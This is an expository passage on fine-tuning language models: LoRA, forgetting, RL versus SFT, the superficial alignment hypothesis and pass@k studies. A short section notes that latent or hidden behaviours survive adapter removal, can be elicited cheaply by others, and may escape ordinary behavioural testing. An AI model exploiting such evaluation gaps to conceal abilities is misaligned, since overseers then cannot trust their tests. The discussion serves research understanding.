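A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. If the *rank* $r$ is 8, $A$ is 8 by 4,096 and $B$ is 4,096 by 8, so together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.39% as many. Their product is also 4,096 by 4,096, so LoRA can adjust every entry of $W$, but not independently. $A$ reduces the layer's 4,096 inputs to eight numbers, and $B$ turns those eight into changes to the 4,096 outputs. The scaling factor $\alpha$ is a setting chosen before training. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

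Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains that one server can hold a single base model and many of these corrections, or *adapters*. Switching an adapter off restores the base model exactly, so in that sense LoRA isolates what fine-tuning added. But while the adapter is on, its correction applies to every input to the layer, whatever its subject.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate (the step size of gradient descent) for each. On typical SFT datasets, high-rank LoRA lowered the loss as quickly as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters did too at first, but then learned more slowly, apparently because they ran out of capacity. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA also did worse when applied only to the attention layers,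 even with the same number of trainable weights. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning, which is consistent with how little information such rewards supply.

Earlier comparisons were less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites Ding and colleagues, who found LoRA 1.96 points behind full fine-tuning on average across more than 100 tasks, using the older T5-base model. In Biderman and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on instruction data but not in continued pre-training. *Task Format* also cites a comparison that used 10 to 20 runs per method and separate data for choosing a checkpoint and for testing. LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points in that comparison on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. These results suggest that the difference in scores is small or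 absent with modest datasets and well-chosen settings, but that large datasets favour full fine-tuning.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can change the weights quite differently even when their scores match. A weight matrix can be broken down into pairs of directions, one in its input and one in its output, each pair with a strength. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA added what they call *intruder dimensions*, strong directions unlike any in the pre-trained matrix, while full fine-tuning added none. According to *The Intruder Threshold* (2026), adjusting the strengths of these dimensions brought back pre-training behaviour, which is good evidence that they cause some of LoRA's forgetting.

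*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model produced a more diffuse change than LoRA, and argues that full fine-tuning isn't simply LoRA with a very high rank. In a reinforcement-learning experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did. It also left unchanged the model's first and last layers, which convert tokens to numbers and back. Two developers using different methods could therefore reach the same score on a task with models that behave differently outside it.

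### Why a pre-trained start helps

Boursier and Flammarion (2026) proved in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that a pre-trained network can learn something from fine-tuning data that a randomly initialized network could not learn from the same data. Pre-training can therefore do more than help a network reach the same solution sooner.

In their setting, each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the correct output is a sum of $m+1$ terms:

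$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{m+1}\max(0,\ x\cdot w_i^*)$$

Each $w_i^*$ is a direction, or feature, and its term measures how far the input points that way. The first layer of the network has one unit for each term, and the second layer adds up their outputs with adjustable weights. Pre-training has already found $m$ of the features. The last unit starts with very small weights that point in a random direction, and fine-tuning has to turn them towards the missing feature.

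After every small change to the first layer, the second layer immediately moves to its best values for the fine-tuning data. Within the first layer, each unit turns at a speed inversely proportional to the square of the length of its weight vector, so the tiny spare unit turns very fast while the others hardly move. In the limit that Boursier and Flammarion analyse, the old features stay fixed and the spare unit turns until it lines up with the missing feature.

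The number of examples this takes is proportional to $d$ and does not depend on $m$. Learning from scratch would take a number at least proportional to $m \times d$. The simulation had 500 input numbers, 20 known features, one missing feature and 4,000 examples. From scratch, the network would have to find 21 directions of 500 numbers each, or 10,500 unknowns, which is too many for 4,000 examples to determine. But those examples were enough to find the 500 numbers of the missing direction.

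The proof requires the new feature to be at right angles to all the old ones, and $d$ to be at least some multiple of $m^2$, so that the spare unit is likely to start in a good position. Training takes longer when the network already has more features, though it needs no more data. Language models probably store far more features than the condition on $d$ allows, and many of them overlap. The theorem therefore explains how starting from a pre-trained model can save data, but it does not predict how much this saves in a language model.

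The simulation's results also depended on how the network was fine-tuned. With one learning rate for both layers, full fine-tuning fitted the training examples almost perfectly but distorted the old features and did badly on new examples. Linear probing kept the old features but never learned the new one. Training the last layer first and then all the weights, a common precaution, worked well at first but eventually distorted the old features about as much as full fine-tuning did. The two-speed method did much better, as did penalizing movement of the first layer away from its pre-trained weights, but both needed many more passes through the data.

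### Forgetting

Researchers call this kind of damage *catastrophic forgetting* and have studied it since the 1980s. It happens because different tasks use the same weights, and the loss for a new task doesn't measure performance on the old ones.

A network with two weights shows how fine-tuning on a new task can undo what a model learned before. Its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. Suppose both weights are 1, so the inputs (1, 1) correctly give 2. The new task is to output 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, gradient descent changes only the first weight, raising it to 3. The inputs (1, 1) now give 4 instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, and training would have found them if the data had also included the old example.

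Putting old examples back into the data is called *replay*. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million weights on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting them and a second kind of addition. Without replay, its accuracy on each task collapsed as it learned the next. The forgetting disappeared when, before each new task, they had a copy of the model generate examples of the earlier ones and mixed these into the training data.

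They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Meta has not published the model's pre-training data, so they used text generated by the model or, as a substitute, data from Olmo 3. A KL penalty that kept the model's predictions on this text close to its original ones removed almost all the forgetting. Training on the Olmo text with the ordinary next-token loss made the forgetting worse, perhaps because the model had a second new body of text to learn. Developers also use replay in practice. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing some of the base model's published training data with text that the base model generated.

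Replay can even help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that mixing in general text let models with 150 million weights use the new data up to 1.87 times more efficiently. But replay can't create spare capacity in a network that has none. Marek and colleagues pre-trained models with 6 million weights mainly on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without losing English, but one pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English.

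A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting by making each update smaller, but the model then needs more steps to learn the new task. LoRA trains very few weights, which might limit forgetting, but results are mixed. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA shifts a model's predictions less than full fine-tuning does. In one test by Marek and colleagues, however, LoRA learned less mathematics than full fine-tuning and forgot more. The test may understate LoRA's performance because they used the same low learning rate for every method, and LoRA usually needs a higher one.

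The wording of training prompts also affects how well a model retains earlier tasks. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on one task and then on a second, using 21 equivalent wordings of the second task's instruction. Scores on the second task were nearly equal across wordings, but scores on the first varied widely. For Llama-2-7b-chat, one way of asking for a summary of an Amazon review left the first task's score 65% lower than the original wording did, and another left it 91% higher. Instructions that gave a lower loss before training usually did less harm, presumably because the model had less to change. A developer who measures only the second task would miss these differences.

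### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Chen and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO on three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, and Countdown, a number puzzle. For SFT, they trained on correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They then measured how far the average score fell on other tasks, including mathematics and refusing harmful requests. The table gives the fall in percentage points, with negative values showing improvement.

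| Model | Task trained on | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: fall elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: fall elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
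| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT caused more forgetting than GRPO in all six cases, and it gained clearly more than GRPO only on the instruction task. Lowering the learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the gain. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that a group of reasoning models lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions after further reinforcement learning.

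Chen and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty was the cause by switching it off, and the results hardly changed, except for Llama models on the instruction task. A simpler algorithm without the group average learned less but forgot about as little as GRPO. The important factor was that the model learned from its own current answers. SFT caused little or no forgetting when it used correct answers that the model had written at the start of each pass through the data. Answers that the model had written only once, before training began, were not enough to prevent forgetting.

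Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *RL's Razor*. A question usually has many good answers. SFT pulls the model towards the ones in the examples, however unusual they are for that model, while reinforcement learning strengthens good answers that the model already gives. The researchers tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it to name any even digit when it saw an even one, and any odd digit when it saw an odd one, then checked how well it still recognised clothes. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task alone, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved.

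They then worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm, at least in a network this small. In language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, and Chen and colleagues found that the relationship did not always hold. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that the divergence does not fully predict forgetting, and that SFT disrupted more of the network's circuits than reinforcement learning did.

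### Abilities that fade during fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning can still make a model forget what it learned earlier in the same run. As the model improves, the problems it always solves no longer produce advantages, so they drop out of training, and later updates can undo the model's ability to solve them. To test the effect of this changing mix of problems, Shen and colleagues saved the successful attempts from a reinforcement-learning run and used them for SFT, once in their original order and once shuffled. For each problem, they compared the model's best success rate at any checkpoint with its rate at the start and at the end.

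With the original order, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's best rates on programming problems averaged 41.8 points above the start, but the model had lost 12.4 of those points by the end. With the shuffled order, it gained 37.5 points and lost only 4.3, so it finished higher. The data were identical, so the order must have caused the difference. In all six combinations of model and task, the original order led to more forgetting, though in two it still gave the better final score. Shuffling isn't possible in a live run, because the later attempts don't exist yet, but replaying earlier successes also reduced the forgetting.

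Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, followed a similar rise and fall in six CLIP-type models, which match images with text. They fine-tuned the models to recognise named classes of object or species. At each checkpoint, they also tested whether a model could match a photograph to a description that left out the name, such as a list of a bird's colours and markings. For deployment, they chose the checkpoint that best matched photographs to names.

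In one run, researchers fine-tuned a model on bird species using only the species' names as training text. Its score for matching unfamiliar species to descriptions that omitted their names rose from about 14% to at least 15.6%, then fell by nearly as much before the deployed checkpoint. The researchers also fine-tuned all six models on ImageNet with four kinds of training text and tested them on separate collections of birds and butterflies. The models' ability to match species to descriptions peaked before the deployed checkpoint in 65 of 72 cases.

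Chance explains part of that count, because the highest of many noisy measurements often comes before the chosen checkpoint. But in 54 of those 65 cases the score fell by more than half a percentage point after its peak, and on ImageNet the peak came early in only 11 of 24 cases. The typical loss was small, between 1.2 and 1.7 points. After the decline in the run that the researchers examined most closely, the network's image features still separated the species well, but the network matched them less reliably to the right descriptions. In some of the bird models, blending the fine-tuned weights with the pre-trained ones restored part of the lost ability.

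## How much information fine-tuning adds

Olmo 3's post-training used less than 1% as many tokens as its pre-training. Some researchers think post-training also accounts for very little of what a finished model knows and can do, an idea known as the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. If they are right, fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities that the base model already has, and pre-training is usually the best place for a developer to start looking for an ability's origin.

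### The hypothesis and the evidence for it

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining". On this view, alignment (turning a base model into an assistant) only teaches the model which of the many formats it has seen to use with users.

If so, a few examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Most came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers judged the model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from an earlier dataset.

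Fine-tuning can work with very few trainable parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of LoRA with only 13 trainable parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Training these with reinforcement learning was enough for an 8-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to score 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

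A prompt can sometimes match the effect of fine-tuning without changing any weights. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) gave base models a system prompt and three sample answers in the style of an assistant. In their tests, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B then matched or beat the fine-tuned versions that the models' developers had released.

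Lin and colleagues also had a Llama 2 chat model answer 1,000 prompts, and checked which token its base model would have chosen at each position. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three choices 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly in words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model was given everything the chat model had already written before it predicted each token. Once an answer has begun "I cannot", even a base model will probably continue with a refusal. Fine-tuning may have changed only one or two tokens in such an answer, but those tokens determine whether the user gets help.

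### Task complexity

The studies so far count different things: examples, weights and words in a prompt. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert all three to one measure, the length of a computer program in bits.

They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs and outputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring answers. In school mathematics, an input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the rule gives 1 for "five" and 0 for a wrong answer. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The *task complexity* at score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that scores at least $\delta$:

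$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

The program may also have access to a model's weights, $\theta$, which do not count towards its length:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The information that the model contains about the task is the difference between the two:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$$

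Suppose the shortest program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems without a pre-trained model is a billion bits long, since it has to handle English as well as arithmetic. If the shortest program that reaches the same score using a certain model is a million bits long, the model contains 999 million bits of information about the task at that score. The hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex, but a short program can do them with a pre-trained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no limit for "short" and no minimum score.

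No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers built three kinds of program and measured their lengths. The first kind contains a prompt, and the second contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs. The third contains the weights of a LoRA adapter, usually stored at 16 bits each. The length includes the Python script and everything stored with it, but not the model or standard software libraries.

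The programs use the model's predictions to compress the text they store. A token takes as many bits as its loss, calculated with base-2 logarithms, so a token to which the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten bits. Examples that the model predicts well therefore add little to the length.

### What the measurements found

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, a small open model, and the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of Olmo 3. They used the version of each model from after pre-training and before mid-training. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. Olmo 3 7B scored 22.63 for English-to-French translation on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100. The table shows some of the programs' results. Each of the last three rows gives the researchers' best score with the model in that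 row.

| Model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, translation | 3,992 bits (0.5 kilobytes) | 34.43 |
| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | 4,358 bits (0.5 kilobytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, mathematics | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) | 67.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B, following instructions | 25 million bits (3 megabytes) | 68.5% |
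| SmolLM3 3B, mathematics | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |

The program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% takes up about as much space as 90 words of plain English, and much of that is code. A prompting program's script is 3,704 bits long before any prompt is added. In general, prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

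The researchers then repeated the mathematics and instruction tests on the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, now hardly improved scores any further. The best scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 in mathematics. They interpret these results to mean that post-training makes abilities from pre-training much easier to reach.

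The result doesn't fully support that interpretation. If post-training had taught a model mathematics from scratch, the programs would also have become shorter, because information stored in the weights doesn't count toward their length. As the researchers note, both models' post-training data included training material for these two tests. The starting checkpoints also predate mid-training, which alone more than doubled Olmo 3 7B's mathematics scores. The short programs for the pre-trained models are better evidence for the hypothesis, because they show how little added information those models needed.

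### What a program's length can show

If someone finds a 4,358-bit program that scores 72.2%, the shortest program with that score can't be longer than that, so finding a short program supports the hypothesis. Finding only long programs doesn't refute it, because a shorter one may still exist.

Such an upper bound can be far too high, as the 6.2-gigabyte program for SmolLM3 shows. The model's three billion weights take up about that much space at 16 bits each, so the program is probably a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. Yet by Vergara-Browne and colleagues' count, the mathematics training data take up only about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. A program that contained these data and repeated the training exactly would produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long. The researchers tried and failed to shorten their programs by combining training examples with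 a few trained parameters, but they don't know whether shorter programs exist.

A short program may also take a lot of computation to find. An adapter trained on the full mathematics dataset of 395,000 examples counts only for the size of its weights. Similarly, the figure of 26 bytes for the parameters that Morris and colleagues trained doesn't include the computation used to choose them.

The other half of the hypothesis, that the tasks are complex without a model, is harder to test. Nobody has a good way to estimate the length of the shortest program that can do school mathematics without a model. It is at most slightly longer than an adapted model, because the program could contain the model. For Olmo 3 7B, that limit is about 112 billion bits. The assumption is easy to accept for translation, but some of the instruction test may be fairly simple. It checks rules such as "do not use commas",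 and the best program using a version of Olmo 3 7B with random weights scored 26.6%.

### Small updates with large effects

The prompt "Answer in French" takes only a few bits to store, yet it changes nearly every word the model writes. It can be this short because the model can already write French. The length of a program measures how much someone has to specify beyond what is already in the model, so a short program can produce complex behavior.

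Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain this with a simple case in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. A single training example showing that the answer is "yes" identifies the rule and removes ten bits of uncertainty, even though the rule may be long and affect thousands of other answers. Fine-tuning might need very few examples for the same reason, if the model already contains several ways of responding and training only has to select the one the developer wants.

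They also define a measure of how much a model has learned from a training run, called *excess description length*:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples, both in bits. If five examples have losses of 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1, the total is 13 bits. If the finished model has an average loss of 1 bit on new examples, five new examples would total 5 bits, so the model has absorbed 8 bits of information that help it with examples it hasn't seen.

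A large change to the weights can also carry almost no useful information. If the training labels are random, a model may memorise them by changing many weights, but it gets no better at predicting new labels, so its excess description length is about zero.

*Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models and reports that drawing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In many cases, a few bits in a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance. Similarly, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that models could learn a behaviour with fewer trainable parameters if they already had a hidden tendency towards it.

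This limits what a developer gains from a small update. Deleting a 26-byte adapter restores the earlier model exactly, but whatever the adapter drew on remains in the weights, and someone else can bring it out with another small update. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to do this, and that testing the model's ordinary behaviour may not distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one.

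### Tasks that keep improving

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that a few examples are often far from enough. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps. Performance $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as

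$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ is 5, ten times as many examples multiply the score by about 1.6. When they examined the mistakes on the mathematics and multi-step questions, they found that 100 examples were enough to fix most errors of format. Errors of reasoning continued to fall as they added more.

They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it rated the first copy's better 84.4% of the time and the second's better only 0.24% of the time. The original evidence for the hypothesis relied on people's preferences between answers, and this result weakens it because graders who like a chatty, well-organised answer can miss that it's wrong.

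Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis can hold even if a few examples don't produce the best possible score. Their definition includes the score because a task may require little information for a good score but a great deal for an excellent one. In their own results, which fit this pattern, Olmo 3 32B reached 72.2% with a program of half a kilobyte, but gaining another six points took a program more than 270 times as long. Steady improvement also doesn't show that the amount of information is large, since Raghavendra and colleagues used at most 7,500 mathematics examples, a tiny amount compared with the trillions of tokens in pre-training.

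The reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis a matter of degree. Unless the hypothesis sets a maximum program length and a minimum score, hardly any single result could contradict it. A short program may also teach the model something new. Raghavendra and colleagues collected facts about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pre-training data ended, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The model can't have learned these facts in pre-training, yet a program could store one of them in very few bits.

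According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Lambert also considers the hypothesis incomplete in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because performance on many tasks levels off only after considerable post-training. In the Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert calls the hypothesis wrong because post-training changes much more than style, but agrees that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies what is in the base model. Lambert argues that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can improve a model's mathematics far more than training on millions of worked examples. Lambert takes this as a sign that the model is strengthening methods it picked up in pre-training, though it's often hard to tell whether a skill is entirely new.

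## Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

Lambert thinks reinforcement learning (RL) mostly strengthens methods a model picked up in pre-training, while others think it can give a model abilities it didn't have. Both sides agree that RL helps models get more problems right at the first attempt, but they disagree about whether the base model would have found the same answers with more attempts.

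### Counting attempts with pass@k

*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If RL raises the success rate per attempt from 5% to 80%, a 16-fold increase, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises only from 96% to nearly 100%.

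Suppose a test has 100 problems, and the base model solves 60 of them in 5% of attempts and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 is 3% and its pass@64 is about 58%. RL then raises the success rate to 80% on 55 of the 60 problems but lowers it to zero on the remaining five. The model is now far more reliable, with a pass@1 of 44%, but its pass@64 falls to 55% because it can solve fewer different problems.

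Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ attempts at each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ attempts would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A model is more likely to get credit for a lucky guess when $k$ is large. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the correct answer at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

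### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. The RL versions solved more problems on the first attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-weight base model was about nine points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts. On this view, RL *sharpens* a model by making some of the solutions it could already write more probable and others less so.

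Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it could solve, which it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the problems, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a guess is very unlikely to pass all the software tests.

The researchers also found that the base model assigned the RL model's solutions about the same probability as its own most typical answers. This test covered only two AIME problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

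One reason to expect sharpening is that GRPO gets no training signal from a problem if every attempt at it fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this rules out learning from the problems that most require new methods. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions doesn't have this limitation. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's written solutions beat the base model at every value of $k$.

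Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right after it, when the model always chose its most probable token. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once. However, these problems were not very hard for the base model. It solved them 23.5% of the time on average, and eight attempts were enough for 78% of them, so the result provides little evidence about harder problems.

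Part of the early gain from RL on math problems comes from learning the required answer format. In a related experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Du and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was also in that format. A short RL run raised the score from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share of answers in the right format rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less during the short run, but it rose from 30.0% to 40.8% over another 2,000 training steps, so longer training improved the reasoning too.

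No experiment can prove that a base model could never produce a given solution. Softmax gives every token some probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. In practice, an ability counts as "new" if the base model shows it too rarely to detect in a realistic number of attempts.

### Gains and losses in the same run

A model's pass@k score can fall even when the model learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve others. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with GRPO solved 5.4% of problems that the base model had not solved, but failed on 6.3% that the base model could solve.

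Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the losses. The slope of pass@k with respect to the success rate $p$ is

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

RL software often samples eight attempts at each problem. If one of them is correct, the best estimate of $p$, the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt, is 1/8. At that rate the model is practically certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts, and the slope of pass@256 with respect to $p$ is less than a trillionth. More training on the problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256. But the training continues to make the model's most common solutions more probable and its other solutions less probable, and some of those other solutions might have solved different problems.

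When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 epochs on about 7,500 mathematics problems, its average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth epoch and the last, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. Luck probably accounts for some of the new successes, since a model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem has a 46% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

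In a more direct test, the researchers trained the model only on problems for which all eight of its attempts were wrong. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, but the researchers gave each wrong attempt a reward of −1, which makes that attempt less probable and leaves more probability for other solutions. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's level on the difficult tests.

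The researchers turned this idea into a method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. On AIME 2025, the method reached a pass@256 of 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO. The competition has only 30 problems, so the lead over the base model is just three. On three larger tests, the method's pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's. These results are stronger evidence that RL can preserve the base model's solutions than that it adds many new ones.

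### Arithmetic problems of known depth

Alibaba has not published the Qwen models' pre-training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether an apparently new ability was already there before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training 100-million-weight models from scratch on artificial data.

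A program generated each problem as a network of quantities that depend on one another, then put it into words. "A zoo has three elephants and twice as many lions. How many animals are there?" takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The same calculation could be about teachers in schools, so the researchers could control a problem's depth, meaning its number of operations, separately from its subject. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

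In one experiment, researchers pre-trained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied GRPO to copies of it, using 200,000 examples with either 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. On new problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever examples they used, as the sharpening view predicts.

RL could, however, extend the model's abilities to deeper problems. In 128 attempts, the pre-trained model occasionally solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those with 15 to 20. Training on the 11–14 range raised pass@128 on both groups, by up to 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too hard. RL needed problems just beyond what pre-training had covered, which the model could still occasionally solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call this range the "edge of competence".

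Another experiment tested whether RL could transfer an ability from one subject to another. Pre-training covered the first subject at every depth from 2 to 20 operations, but included only two-operation problems about the second. RL then trained the model on equal amounts of both subjects at all depths. When the second subject made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, RL failed to transfer the deeper reasoning to it. With 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems about it, and RL added up to 60 points to pass@128.

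One per cent of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million tokens, so the model saw many examples, but all of them were of the simplest kind. Pre-training supplied the vocabulary and basic steps of the second subject, and RL was needed to combine them into long solutions. Because the ability depended on both stages, it would make little sense to attribute it to only one.

### Building shortcuts from known steps

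Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, designed a task that let them recognise when a model had invented a new method. The model had to reduce a string of letters to a single letter using known rules, which might turn "ae" into "c" or "bc" into "a". In pre-training, it saw only single applications of rules. In the RL stage, it earned a reward for reaching the right final letter within 256 tokens. The harder problems could not be solved within that limit by applying one rule at a time.

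The pre-trained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single rules by about step 12,500. The researchers could check every shortcut against the rules, so they know the model was not merely exploiting the reward with invalid steps.

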